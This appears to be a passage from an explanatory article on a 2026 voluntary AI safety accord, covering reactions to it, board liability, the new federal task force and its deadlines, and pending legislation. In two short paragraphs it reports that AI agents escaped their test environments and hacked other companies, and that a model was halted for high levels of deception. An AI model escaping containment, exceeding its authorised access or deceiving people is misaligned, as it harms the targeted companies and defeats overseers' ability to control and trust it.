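David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility for the safe development of their products". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start that companies would add to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

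The accord's speed also counts in its favour. It took one meeting to sign, while Congress was at an impasse. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus on AI legislation had been "elusive", according to Duball. The board committee may also have more legal effect than the accord's supporters have claimed. In Delaware, where most of the signatories are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore warnings about a company's central risks. Boeing's directors settled such a case over aircraft safety for $237.5 million in 2021. If a committee received an auditor's warning and did nothing, shareholders would have a written record to use in a suit.

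The events of summer 2026 support Ben Buchanan's view that voluntary pledges are not enough. AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, and Sanger notes that developers discovered nearly all the cases afterwards. He adds that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own planes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

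The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Sanger reports that the model had shown high levels of deception. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly cite this as a costly decision that no law required. But the accord would not have required it either because, like the 2023 text, it sets no test result that would oblige a company to stop.

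### What has happened under the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse but, as Duball noticed, left out the FTC. Five days later he put the FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The official who could bring a deception case over a broken promise therefore helps lead the body that oversees the accord. That might make a case easier to prepare, or make the FTC reluctant to embarrass the White House.

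The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

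- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum standards for its controls and aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The 2023 commitments had no such dates, and journalists will be able to check whether each company has announced a process and named an auditor. But companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to measure against. The board meeting is only an aim, and the White House did not mention publishing the standards or the audits. As of early December, no company had reported the results of an audit under the accord.

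### Whether Congress will replace the promises

A federal law would end most of the argument over the expiry clause, because it would count as a regulation under almost any reading of the clause. The most likely candidate is the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

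Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so an AI bill would need Republican votes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to help write and advance such bills.
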